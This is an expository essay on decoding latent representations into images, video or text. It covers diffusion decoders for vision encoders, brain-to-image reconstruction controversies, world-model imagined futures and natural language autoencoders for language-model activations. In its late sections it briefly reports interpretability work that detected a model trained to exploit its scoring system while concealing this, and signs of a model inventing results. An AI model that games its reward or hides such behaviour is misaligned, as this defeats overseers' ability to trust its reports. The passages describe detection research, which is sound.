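A classifier turns an image into a label and has no connections leading back down to the pixels. Most self-supervised encoders, which learn from unlabelled images, also lack these connections. They often learn by giving similar outputs for two altered copies of the same photograph. A joint-embedding predictive model predicts an encoder's output for a hidden part of an image rather than its pixels, and a brain scanner only records activity. To turn such representations into pictures or text, researchers train a decoder afterwards on pairs of images and representations.

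A separately trained decoder does not affect what the representation contains, and the original system never uses it. Its pictures depend on both the representation and what the decoder has learned about how images usually look.

### Training a decoder on a finished network

The decoder is usually a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. Training repeats these steps:

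1. Pass a training image x through the finished encoder to get its representation r.
2. Add random noise to x.
3. Give the decoder the noisy image and r, and have it predict the noise.
4. Change the decoder's weights to make the prediction more accurate, leaving the encoder alone.

When there is a lot of noise, r is the best guide to the original image, so the decoder learns to rely on it. To make a new picture, we start from pure noise and have the decoder remove it a little at a time while r stays fixed. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same r.

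Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, call this representation-conditioned diffusion. Their rule for reading the results is that a representation encodes what many samples generated from it have in common, but not what varies greatly between them.

They applied the rule to two parts of several self-supervised networks. The backbone is the main network, whose output people use for other tasks. The projector is a small network on top of it, where the training objective applies, and people usually discard it after training. Samples from a backbone representation of an animal hardly varied, and even the animal's pose and size stayed the same. Samples from the projector varied much more, which suggests that the backbone retains more information about the image. A simple classifier supports this without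 using the decoder, since it was about ten percentage points more accurate on the backbone's output than on the projector's.

Bordes and colleagues also altered a photograph and checked whether the samples changed with it. Training had encouraged the networks to ignore changes of scale and colour, but samples from the backbone still followed the object's size, the background colours, and whether the photograph was in colour or greyscale. They did not follow vertical shifts. In another test, Bordes and colleagues slightly altered a photograph of a dog to mislead a classifier. The decoder for that classifier's representation then drew a lion, so the picture reflected the classifier's mistake and not what a person would see.

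*Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) uses the same kind of decoder to show what a model predicts for a hidden region. The decoder receives the predictor's output averaged over that region, and the researchers again treat whatever the samples share as information in the representation.

### Prior and evidence

The reading rule assumes that samples resemble each other only because of the representation. Bayes' rule shows when this is false. A perfectly trained decoder samples from

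p(x|r) = p(r|x) p(x) / p(r)

where p(x), the decoder's prior, is the distribution of the images it trained on. The evidence is p(r|x), the probability of this representation given each possible image. If r carries no information, p(r|x) is the same for every image and equals p(r). The two cancel, which leaves p(x|r) = p(x). The decoder then draws a random image from its training distribution, and that image is just as sharp as one drawn from an informative representation.

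If the latent carried no information about the image, a decoder trained to minimize squared error would draw a blurred average of all the training images, and the blur would reveal the problem. A single picture from a diffusion decoder would not reveal it, but several pictures drawn from the same latent would, because they would have little in common.

The problem is harder to notice when the representation is partly informative. Suppose r encodes only that the object is a banana, and 99 percent of the bananas in the training images are yellow. Twenty samples will all be yellow with probability 0.99^20, or about 82 percent, and by the rule we would conclude that r encodes the colour. To check this, we can encode a photograph of a green banana. If the samples are still yellow, the colour comes from the prior. Bordes and colleagues ran a test of this kind with altered photographs.

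The other half of the rule is safer, because if two images have exactly the same representation but different colours, the representation cannot determine the colour. For this to hold, the samples must have the representation we asked for, which we can check by re-encoding them. Comparing samples from different representations is also safer than interpreting a single row of samples. Bordes and colleagues trained the same kind of decoder on the same photographs for the backbone and the projector, so a difference in the prior is unlikely to explain why one set of samples varied more.

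### Pictures from brain recordings

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small volumes of the brain, called voxels. To reconstruct what someone saw, researchers usually train a translator, often a linear regression, to predict an image model's latents from the voxels. A generator already trained on a huge collection of images then turns the predicted latents into a picture.

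This arrangement can break the reading rule in another way. Suppose the brightness of an image varies with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the recording gives the brightness plus noise with a variance of 100. A correct sampler would produce nearly the full range of brightness, with a standard deviation of 0.995. The regression outputs its single best guess, which is almost always between −0.2 and 0.2. A generator that treats this guess as exact will draw every image with close to average brightness, so the samples will have nearly the same brightness even though the recording contains almost no information about it.

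*Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) tested two methods that had produced realistic reconstructions, one by Takagi and Nishimoto and the other, Brain-Diffuser, by Ozcelik and VanRullen. Both translate brain activity into features from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and both generate the image with a text-to-image diffusion model. The paper compared them with an older method, iCNN, which adjusts an image until its features in a recognition network match those predicted from brain activity.

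The two newer methods used the Natural Scenes Dataset, which has up to 30,000 recordings per person. Shirakawa and colleagues plotted the CLIP text features of its images and found only about 40 clusters, each of which they could describe in a word, such as "giraffe" or "tennis". The training and test images overlapped considerably, and many test images closely matched training images, even in layout. A second dataset, Deeprecon, has about 8,000 recordings per person. Its test images include photographs from categories absent from training, as well as artificial shapes.

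On the Natural Scenes Dataset, Brain-Diffuser captured most of the layout and meaning of the test images. On Deeprecon, both newer methods still produced realistic scenes, even when the person had seen a simple geometric shape, but the results were much less like what the person had seen. The older method gave recognizable results on both datasets.

Further checks showed which parts of the newer methods failed:

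- **Unseen categories.** The researchers removed one cluster at a time from the training data and then tested on it. The predicted CLIP features often never matched the correct cluster. With a training set of the same size that included the cluster, they did much better.
- **Individual images.** The researchers compared the predicted features with those of the correct test image and all 8,859 training images. CLIP features picked out the correct image almost 0 percent of the time, while intermediate features of the recognition network did moderately well.
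- **The generator alone.** The researchers gave the generators the true latents of an image, as if the translation from the brain had been perfect. The newer methods returned images with a similar meaning but a different appearance. The older method came close to the original.

The CLIP features could have contained information even though the score for individual images was low. Someone who always knew the correct cluster and guessed at random among its roughly 220 images would be right only about 0.45 percent of the time.

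Shirakawa and colleagues explain the failure on unseen categories with a property of linear regression. Its prediction for a new recording is always a weighted sum of the training features:

ŷ = m1 y1 + m2 y2 + ... + mN yN

where y1 to yN are the features of the N training images and the weights m depend on the recording. If the training images form a few tight clusters, nearly every prediction lies in the small region those clusters span. They call this output dimension collapse. In simulations, adding more clusters solved the problem even when the total number of training examples stayed the same, and the number of clusters required grew roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions.

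They conclude that the realistic images came largely from classifying brain activity into familiar categories and letting the generator fill in the rest. The experiments support this for the two methods they tested, on one person from each dataset. The experiments do not show that the recordings lack finer detail, since the older method recovered some of it. Yukiyasu Kamitani, one of the article's authors, also helped develop the older method, so a repeat of the comparison by an independent group would be useful.

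### The dispute over imagined pictures

Reconstructing something a person imagines is harder because the signal is weaker and nobody else can see the imagined picture. *Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026), a review of the field, reports that one method's accuracy fell from 83 percent for seen images to 57 percent for imagined ones, where guessing would give 50 percent. Another method's accuracy fell only from 84 to 78 percent.

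In 2024, Koide-Majima, Nishimoto and Majima reported reconstructing natural images that people had memorized and then imagined. They added CLIP features and a random sampling step to the older method. In *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2025) reran the 2024 study's published code and raised several objections.

One problem was selective reporting. The main figures showed reconstructions from only one of the three participants, and the results for the others looked worse. Even for the featured participant, reconstructions of images that the original article had left out were poorer. The method gives different results each time it runs, and Shirakawa and colleagues could not consistently match the quality of the published examples.

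They also objected to the scoring, which compared images using the same features that the method had optimized. They reconstructed images from the CLIP features alone, and the results looked quite unlike the targets. Yet comparing CLIP features still matched these reconstructions to the correct image in a pair about 75 percent of the time. With pixel correlation, accuracy was near chance. Pixel correlation is a harsh test, because a correctly drawn dog in the wrong place would fail it. But removing the CLIP features and the sampling step also made no consistent difference on several independent measures of similarity. The sampling step changed pixel values by only about 5 on average, on a scale from 0 to 255.

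*FAQ (English)*, a web page by the original study's team, defends the study's evaluation but does not mention the reanalysis. It reports 75.3 percent accuracy for the team's method and 50.3 percent for the older one, and argues that scoring each method with its own similarity measure makes the comparison fair. The team did not use human judges because the results would depend on who the judges were. They had prepared a test with human judges, but the reviewers did not ask for it.

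Using each method's own measure treats the methods alike, but it does not show that either one's images resemble the targets. An accuracy of 75 percent is also less impressive than it sounds, because a method can reach it by detecting only which broad group an image belongs to. Suppose ten test images fall into two equal groups, such as animals and objects. Such a method will always choose the correct image over the five in the other group, and will do so half the time against the other four in the same group, for an average of 78 percent. Human judges who chose among similar images would provide better evidence. The group behind the reanalysis also has a stake in the result, since the study claimed to improve on a method from Kamitani's laboratory.

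### Controls for what the decoder adds

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, explain why a realistic picture is weak evidence that a reconstruction is genuine. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often a result occurs with genuine reconstructions than with spurious ones. In their illustration, 95 percent of genuine reconstructions look realistic, but so do 90 percent of spurious ones, a ratio of only 1.06. If genuine reconstructions pick out the correct image from 100 candidates 90 percent of the time, and spurious ones 1 percent of the time, the ratio is 90. The controls below make it less likely that a picture will pass when the representation lacks the information.

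The first control is to give the decoder shuffled or random representations. Shirakawa and colleagues did this in the 2024 article by shuffling each voxel's values across the test images, which destroys any link between a recording and what the person saw. They then made five images for each target and kept the one most similar to it, as Takagi and Nishimoto had done, and some of the results looked convincing. Selection explains part of this, because if one attempt in ten looks right by luck, the best of five will look right 41 percent of the time (1 − 0.9^5). The control should therefore go through the whole procedure, including any selection.

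Shuffling voxels separately also creates patterns that no brain would produce. Zhang and colleagues suggest substituting a real recording from another trial and measuring how far the score falls. It helps to do this twice, with a recording for an image from a different category and then with one from the same category. Suppose a method scores 80 percent, where chance is 50. The score falls to 50 with a recording from another category, but only to 74 with one from the same category. Then only 6 of the 30 points above chance depend on the particular image, and the rest come from knowing its category. Of ten studies of imagined pictures that Zhang and colleagues examined, only one fully reported a control of this general kind.

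For an artificial network, one control is a randomly initialized encoder, and Bordes and colleagues include samples from one. Comparing it with a trained encoder shows what training changed. But random weights can preserve a lot of information about an image, so pairing images with the wrong representations is a better test of what the decoder can draw without the right information.

Another test is to hold out whole categories from the decoder's training. If a decoder has never trained on bicycles but draws one from the representation of a bicycle, the shape must come from the representation. Failure is harder to interpret, because the representation may contain the shape even if the decoder can't draw it. In a brain-reading pipeline, giving the generator the true latents helps to locate the problem. If it still can't draw the object, the failure is at least partly due to the generator.

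Comparing a weak decoder with a strong one can show how much of a picture comes from the prior. In the 2024 article, Shirakawa and colleagues tried to recover images from each layer of VGG19, a recognition network with 19 layers. Adjusting the pixels directly, with no learned prior, gave reasonable results up to about the 11th layer. A network whose structure favours image-like patterns, but which was not trained on natural images, worked up to the 13th, and a generator trained on natural images worked up to the 15th.

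If a weak decoder reproduces a detail, a learned prior can't have supplied it. If only a strong decoder does, the detail could come from the prior or the representation, since a good prior also helps the decoder extract information that is hard to read. To tell which, we can compare the detail with the original across many images. If the decoder gets the colour of cars right far more often than it could by knowing only that they are cars, it must be getting that information from the representation.

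The final control is identification among similar candidates. Pairwise tests are common, but they can be far too easy. Suppose a test set has k equally large categories, and a method picks correctly between categories with probability q but guesses within them. In the 2024 article, Shirakawa and colleagues show that its accuracy in a large test set is

accuracy = 0.5/k + (1 − 1/k) q

With q = 1, this gives 75 percent for two categories and 95 percent for ten. A method could therefore score 95 percent without capturing anything that distinguishes one giraffe from another. If all the candidates were giraffes, the same method would score 50 percent.

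An identification score is hard to interpret without knowing the candidates and how the test measured similarity. For one set of imagined pictures reconstructed by the older method, Zhang and colleagues report 66 percent accuracy with human judges but 42 percent with an automatic comparison of CLIP features. Chance was 50 percent in both tests.

### Inverting an encoder one level at a time

A decoder that goes straight from a deep representation to pixels has to supply all the missing detail at once. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generation as Reverse Encoding*, instead work back through two layers of a frozen encoder, a deep one that mainly captures what is in the image and a shallow one that retains more colour and spatial detail. Their model generates the deep representation from a class label, generates the shallow representation from the deep one, and then decodes the shallow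 representation to pixels.

They compare its reconstructions with those of a decoder that works directly from the encoder's final layer. That decoder turned a grey hat red, while theirs kept it grey. Over a standard set of photographs, their reconstructions scored 30.25 decibels on a measure of pixel accuracy and the other decoder's scored 18.09, which means theirs had about a sixteenth of the squared error. Their decoder was also less than a quarter of the size. Most of this advantage probably comes from reconstructing images from the shallow representation, which still contains the detail. The red hat may mean that the final layer doesn't record the colour, or only that the other decoder failed to recover it.

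Shi and colleagues designed the system to generate images, but it could also help with interpretation. We could hold a photograph's deep representation fixed and resample the shallow one, as in a deep hierarchy. The model learned each step from examples, including the step between layers, so a prior enters there too. If the hat stays grey in every draw, we still need to rule out the prior, for instance by trying a photograph of a red hat.

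### Training the encoder and the diffusion decoder together

A diffusion autoencoder's encoder and decoder are trained together, so the decoder influences what the representation contains. Good pictures still reveal little about how the latents divide up the information. Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning*, trained a small diffusion autoencoder with 25 random seeds on images of simple 3D scenes. The final reconstructions were similarly good, but the latents differed widely in how well they separated factors such as shape and colour.

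The runs fell into two groups early in training. Reconstruction improved quickly in one group while the latents remained mixed, whereas reconstruction and disentanglement improved together more gradually in the other. Rasal and colleagues suspected that the first group relied on shortcuts inside the decoder, which carry detail from the noisy input image directly to the output. The decoder can use these to remove noise without well-organized latents. Cutting the shortcuts improved disentanglement but made reconstruction much worse.

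They therefore replaced the shortcuts with adjustable connections that start almost closed, and began training with a narrower range of noise levels. These changes made the results depend less on the random seed in many of their experiments. As with a variational autoencoder, even if one training run produces sharp images, the latents may mean something different in the next.

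## Latents that have no picture: time, action and abstract concepts

A latent for a plan, a debt or a promise has no obvious picture, unlike one for hair colour. Clamping such a latent and running the model downward produces particular scenes in which somebody plans, owes or promises something. Each scene also has a setting, a cast and other details unrelated to the latent.

Sometimes a longer sample is enough to show what a latent encodes. A photograph of a pendulum at its lowest point looks the same whether the pendulum is swinging left or right, but two consecutive frames show the direction. A debt is harder to show because it can last for years without being visible.

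### Scenes about owing money

Suppose a model generates short silent videos of everyday life, and one of its latents stands for owing money. We clamp the latent and get twenty videos. In one, a man takes banknotes from his sister and writes the sum in a notebook. In another, a tenant switches off the lights when the landlord knocks. In a third, a woman at a bar pats her empty pockets while the barman adds a line to her tab. A viewer who didn't know what the latent stood for could defend any of these readings:

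- owing money
- borrowing, the event that starts a debt
- being owed money, which is the same relation from the other side
- obligations of any kind, including favours and promises
- being short of money
- embarrassment in front of someone
- keeping a record of a sum

More scenes would rule out some of these readings. If one shows a wealthy company delaying payment to a supplier, the latent probably isn't about being short of money. Broader readings are much harder to rule out, because every scene about a debt is also a scene about an obligation. Suppose 90 percent of the obligations in the model's videos involve money. If the latent stood for obligations in general, the probability that all twenty scenes involved money would be 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. Twenty scenes about money therefore favour the narrower reading by a factor of only about 8. A viewer who initially thought the broader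 reading was ten times as likely should still slightly prefer it.

Generating more scenes may never show whether a latent encodes "owes" or "is owed", since every debt has both a debtor and a creditor. A loan and a gift can look identical when the money changes hands, because they differ in what the two people expect afterwards. A longer video might show a repayment, but people don't always repay loans, and they sometimes return gifts.

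Plans and causes involve things that don't happen in the scene. Someone may plan to take the bus but walk if it is late, and if the bus arrives on time, the video looks the same as it would if they had no backup plan. A video of rain followed by a wet street fits both a latent for causation and a latent for one thing merely following another. To tell them apart, we would have to remove the rain, leave everything else alone, and see whether the street stays dry.

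### Watching a world model's imagined futures

Some agents work out the consequences of their actions in a form that we can turn into video. They use a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what will follow each action. The best-known examples are the Dreamer agents, which learn by reinforcement, meaning from rewards. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) sets out how the world model in the third version works. To imagine a future, the agent repeats these steps:

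1. Compute a memory state, h, from the previous state and action.
2. Draw a latent, z, given h, without looking at any new image.
3. Predict the reward from h and z, and choose the next action.

A decoder can also turn h and z into an image at every step, which gives a video of the imagined future. According to the survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), Dreamer agents learn how to act and how to value situations entirely from the imagined latents, so they don't need this video. The decoder mainly regularizes training and provides a way to check the latents.

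Still, learning to reconstruct images strongly affects what the latents contain. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) tested this by preventing either the image reconstruction or the reward and value predictions from shaping the latents, and found that Dreamer's performance depended mostly on reconstruction. Because reconstruction helps shape the latents, Dreamer's frames are more closely connected to them than frames from a decoder added after training would be.

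In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), the fourth version of Dreamer became the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft by learning only from recorded play. The project page shows some of its imagined practice sequences as video, so anyone who knows the game can check whether objects in them behave as they should.

Finding the source of an error takes more care. *LePlanner* (2026) describes a controller that plans with an already trained world model whose latents are lists of 192 numbers. Its developers trained decoders afterwards and compared three rows of images: the real frames, the same frames after encoding and decoding, and the decoded predictions. Any difference between the second and third rows comes from the world model's predictions. The developers attribute any difference between the first two to the decoder, but the encoder could also have discarded the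 missing detail.

In a task with two rooms, the first two rows matched closely, but the imagined agent got stuck against the dividing wall, while the real one went through the doorway and still reached its goal. In a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block, the decoder's own images were blurry, so blur in the predictions was weak evidence of a fault in the world model. A good plan can also be hard to recognize in that task, because the agent often had to go around the block before pushing it, and the early frames could look as if it was ignoring the block.

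The frames may also omit objects. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) decodes imagined futures for a similar block-pushing task. The block appears in the right place but with a blurry rotation, and irrelevant objects have almost vanished. This agrees with the paper's results from linear probes, simple models trained to predict one property from the latents. In a lifting task, an irrelevant block sometimes appears in the wrong place, which the paper attributes to hallucination by the decoder.

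Even a perfect decoder would leave things out, because it draws only what the agent would see at that moment. Suppose the agent saw a key in the last room and now faces a blank wall. Its memory state may record where the key is, but the frame shows only the wall. We could test for this memory by making the imagined agent walk back and checking whether a key appears. The frames also omit the predicted reward, the estimated value of the situation, and the actions the agent considered but rejected.

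Decoding a latent into a map can be more informative than decoding it into a photograph. In *See What I Need, Dream What I Want* (2026), a navigation system predicts a latent for the scene 0.4 seconds ahead, and decoders turn it into free space, depth and object layout. The area shared by the decoded and true maps of occupied space was 34.81 percent of their combined area. Four standard image encoders reached at most 29.79 percent, even though they received the real future image. Predicting such latents during training also reduced collisions from 18.05 to 13.45 percent of episodes.

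Some recent agents learn without an image decoder. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) removes it, and *Dreamer-CDP* trains one separately just for visualization. *Looped World Models* (2026) notes that MuZero, an older agent, predicts rewards, values and actions without reconstructing observations. Anyone who wants to see these agents' imagined futures has to deal with the problems of a separately trained decoder.

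### Putting activations into words

Text may be a better display for abstract latents than video, because English has words for debts and promises. Most work on this uses language models. An activation is the list of numbers that a language model computes at one layer for one token (a word or part of a word).

One approach trains a second model to answer questions about activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained such a model, called an oracle, on about a million examples with known answers, such as whether a review was positive or which words came just before. The oracle was tested on models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability tool. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) instead uses the results of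 other interpretability procedures as its training answers.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for known answers by training two models together. A verbalizer describes an activation h in a few short paragraphs, z. A reconstructor reads only the description and tries to recover the activation, giving ĥ(z). The reconstructor learns to reduce the squared error, and reinforcement learning gives the verbalizer the reward

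r = −||h − ĥ(z)||²

This reward doesn't require readable English, and in early experiments some runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. Both models therefore first learn from summaries in which Claude guesses what a language model would be attending to in a piece of text. After full training, the reconstructions account for about 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations.

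Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line included "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to be about a mouse, turned both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. When they added the difference strongly enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house", though the method worked only about half the time. This is good evidence that the description captured a plan the model had not yet carried out.

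The descriptions are informative overall but often wrong in detail. Lek, Xia and colleagues (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, 2026) tested four natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente's team had released. A reader with only the descriptions answered 79 to 86 percent of classification questions about the source text correctly. Yet the text contradicted or failed to support more than three-quarters of the descriptions' claims. Some of those claims may still be true of the model's internal state. For example, the planned rhyme "rabbit" did not appear in the first line of the couplet, so a check against the text could count a correct description of the plan as unsupported.

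Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successful reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation, and that a false description can also identify one. Results from an earlier text decoder support their point. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the decoder's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations better.

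The strongest evidence comes from *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, which began training one system on deliberately false summaries. That system eventually explained 68 percent of the variance, compared with 70 percent for a normal system, even though 99.3 percent of its claims were implausible. The false summaries usually quoted the final word correctly, which may be most of what the reconstructor needs. Training on only the last paragraph of ordinary summaries, which describes the final word, gave 67 percent.

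Lek and colleagues also found that some correct information earns no reward. If activations and their reconstructions have length 1, the smallest possible average error for a given description is

2 − 2||μ||

where μ is the average of all the activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The average is zero, so the error is 2. A description that narrows it down to east or west rules out half the possibilities, but the average is still zero and the error is still 2. Lek and colleagues fixed this by having the reconstructor remove noise from a blurred copy of the activation, where knowing "east or west" does help. This kept most of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in unsupported claims.

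They also tested whether descriptions capture relations, which were ambiguous in the scenes about debt. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" use the same words but have different lenders. The test divides the probability a reader gives the correct answer after seeing the matching description by the probability it gives after seeing the near-twin's description. Across 12 sets of questions, most of them about properties other than relations, training raised this ratio from about 2 or 3 to between 3 and 11, so the descriptions carry more than the general topic.

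They do much worse with causes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, edited prompts to find out what caused odd behaviour in language models. One model gave the wrong range for a function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then asked an AI agent to predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. Access to a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle did not improve its predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but explicitly linked them for only 0.6 percent of the edits that worked, so the reader had to guess at causation from the two appearing together.

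The text decoder can also supply facts of its own. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested a trained activation decoder on questions such as what a country's currency is. It answered 64 percent correctly, but so did the same language model when given the original text instead of activations. When facts were stored in the decoder but not in the target model, the decoder sometimes answered with those facts. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes the opposite failure, in which an oracle trained on activations involving a secret concept becomes unable to report it.

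In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) provide better evidence that descriptions can add something. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a book's date, a blogger's age, and an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, it did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text. The stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the benefit may be smaller for more capable models.

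Bazzani and Mossing also found that how long a stretch to examine depends on the concept. Averaging activations over several tokens made a secret word harder to recover, because it showed up mainly at the start of the model's answer. But averaging made it easier to detect that a model was inventing a result, because signs of this ran through the whole invented passage. The benefit disappeared once the average extended beyond that passage. A latent for a debt or a plan might likewise be easier to read over a long stretch than at a single moment.

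### Brains running downward

People can also generate images from the top down, by imagining them. *Generative Feedback Explains Distinct Brain Activity Codes for Seen and Mental Images* (Breedlove, St-Yves et al., 2020) modelled mental imagery as a signal passing down through the visual system, from high-level areas to low-level ones. High-level areas are less sensitive to fine detail, so a signal that starts there should be unable to restore all the detail in low-level areas. Brain scans of people who imagined and then viewed hundreds of pictures supported this prediction. In low-level areas, each voxel responded to a larger region of the picture, and to coarser patterns, when people imagined it than when they saw it.

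Favila, Kuhl and Winawer (2022), in *Perception and memory have distinct spatial tuning properties in human visual cortex*, found something similar when people remembered where they had seen things. Spatial precision fell about threefold from early to late visual areas when people were looking, but the early areas had no such advantage when they were remembering. These experiments suggest that even a brain's own images leave out much of what its visual areas can represent. They concern position and visual detail, though, so they give little indication of what happens when someone thinks about an abstract concept such as debt.

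Other researchers model dreaming as sampling from a generative model. In *Learning cortical representations through perturbed and adversarial dreaming*, Deperrois, Petrovici and colleagues (2022) trained a network in three phases that stand for wakefulness, deep sleep and dreaming sleep. In the first, the network encodes images and stores their latents. In the second, it regenerates an image from its stored latents and hides parts of it, and the encoder is trained to recover the original latents. In the third, it mixes stored latents with noise and is trained to turn the mixture into images that it classifies as real.

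The dreaming phase made it easier to read an image's category from the latents, and the deep sleep phase made the latents more robust when part of the image was covered. Generating new scenes can therefore help a network learn, but this is not evidence that human dreams serve the same function. Fontaine and Alexandre propose a related account of replay, in which the top of their predictive coding network corresponds to the entorhinal cortex, the main link between the hippocampus and the neocortex. Random activity there during sleep, or a cue during rest, would start the replay. The hippocampus would complete the pattern, and the visual cortex would then reconstruct the memory from it.

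### A model the size of a cortex

A world model as large as the human cortex would have many latents active at once. Clamping one and sampling the others from the prior would show it only in typical circumstances, but its meaning could depend on context. "Owing money" might give a gentle reminder over coffee when combined with "old friend", and a threat when combined with "gangster". A million latents form about 500 billion pairs, so nobody could examine every combination.

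Some of the latent's effects would not be visible. A debt might change someone's tone of voice, cause a tight feeling in the stomach, or create an urge to cross the street, and each would need its own display. The effect would also have to survive every level between the latent and the output. If there were ten levels and each preserved the effect 90 percent of the time, it would reach the output only about 35 percent of the time. A bland sample might therefore be caused by a failure at any level in between.

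Steven Byrnes's warning about the number of unlabelled entries in a brain-like system applies here. Even with only a million latents, viewing 59 samples of each at five seconds per sample would take one person about 41 working years, and the system would have learned much more by then.

Optimistically, people wouldn't have to read the text descriptions themselves, because other AI systems can search and summarize them. These descriptions already reveal some very abstract content. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, while hiding that it was doing so. AI agents with access to descriptions of the model's activations identified this motive without seeing its training data. The descriptions also seemed to carry over well to further-trained versions of a model, which would help with a system that keeps learning, though the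 team did not study this carefully.

But in the same study, descriptions from a later layer of the model did not reveal the motive, so an investigator has to know which layer to examine. Each description also takes about 500 tokens to write, so covering even one transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens is impractical. A cortex-sized model would have far more activity to describe.

A more basic difficulty is that these text decoders start as copies of the language model they describe, so they can already write English and work with similar activations. Researchers might be able to build a decoder for a brain-like system from its own language abilities if it had learned to talk, but if it had learned only to see and act, they would need examples that pair its activations with correct descriptions. They would have no such descriptions for concepts that nobody has put into words.

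## Checking the samples against what the latent does

Hinton and colleagues describe a mental state as the hypothetical world in which a high-level representation would be a true perception, and they hold that generated images show that world. If this is right, looking at a state's samples is enough to learn what the state means.

### Where a state gets its meaning

The claim combines a definition of mental states with the view that samples display them. One advantage of the definition is that it allows for mistakes. When a smudge puts the network into its state for a 3, we want to say that the network has mistaken it for a 3. If the state meant whatever causes it, it would mean "a 3 or a smudge like this one", and the network could never be wrong. The definition also works when an associative memory runs with no image to perceive, and for states that no English word describes.

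The best argument that samples display the right world comes from Bayes' rule:

p(x|z) = p(z|x) p(x) / p(z)

If the model fits the data perfectly and its encoder computes the exact posterior, samples from z have the same distribution as the real images that put the network into state z. The samples would then be representative of what the state responds to.

The rival view is that a state's meaning depends at least partly on what causes it and what it causes. Suppose a farm robot has a high-level state that its decoder turns into a picture of a cow, and somebody changes the decoder's weights so that the same state now produces a picture of a horse. Cows still put the robot into that state, and the state still leads it to fetch the milking machine. If samples determined the state's meaning, the robot would now be mistaking every cow for a horse, even though it still responds to cows correctly.

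A defender of Hinton and colleagues could answer that the altered decoder is no longer a good model of what the robot perceives, so its samples show the wrong hypothetical world. This saves the definition, but it means we have to check the samples against something else, most obviously what sets the state and what the robot does with it.

Research on brains gives another reason to check what later stages use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the information one can read out of a system's activity from the information its later stages use. In human vision, researchers can read an object's category from activity in many brain areas, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorize the object. Researchers often assume that later stages can use whatever a simple linear readout can recover. *How Causal Abstraction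 Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) calls this plausible as a rule of thumb but reports challenges to it in both neuroscience and machine learning. A network's drawings can also fail to show what it uses, as with the discriminative predictive coding network that classified digits best but could hardly draw them.

The claim is also about a complete high-level state, but most of the experiments clamp a single latent. The other latents then vary, so the samples show many different worlds. Those worlds share whatever usually accompanies the latent, including features that don't help set its value.

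### Cows and grass

Suppose a "cow" latent is on in 1 percent of images. When we clamp it on, 90 percent of the samples show grass, and 20 percent of all images contain grass. If the encoder agrees with the model, the probability that an image with grass turns the latent on is

P(cow latent | grass) = 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.2 = 0.045

Nine in ten samples show grass, but the latent is off for more than 95 percent of images with grass. A viewer who predicted from the samples that grass would turn the latent on would nearly always be wrong.

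Comparing clamped samples with unclamped ones helps. By Bayes' rule,

P(grass | latent) / P(grass) = P(latent | grass) / P(latent)

Here both sides equal 4.5. Suppose 95 percent of the clamped samples contain a cow, compared with 1 percent of all images. The ratio for cows is 95, so the latent is on in 95 percent of images with a cow. Among twenty clamped samples, we would expect about 19 with cows and 18 with grass, which gives little reason to prefer one reading over the other, but the ratios differ by a factor of 21. Estimating the ratios takes many unclamped samples, because we need 299 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one cow. Activation maximization favours images with a high p(z|x), so it would be unlikely to produce grass.

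Even the 4.5 percent doesn't show that grass affects the latent. If the encoder responds only to the outline of a cow, the latent will still be on in some grassy images because cows stand on grass. To test whether grass has an effect, we can erase the cow from an image, keep the grass, and encode the result.

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) ran a test of this kind in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites another network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. These features are also latents, but the decoder produces activations instead of images, so researchers usually name a feature after the inputs that activate it most. Han and colleagues studied features of CLIP's image encoder, which divides a picture into patches. One feature, which they named "Despair", was most active at a patch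 of floor in the background. They traced this activation back through the network to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and found that the feature became active only when a frowning face also appeared.

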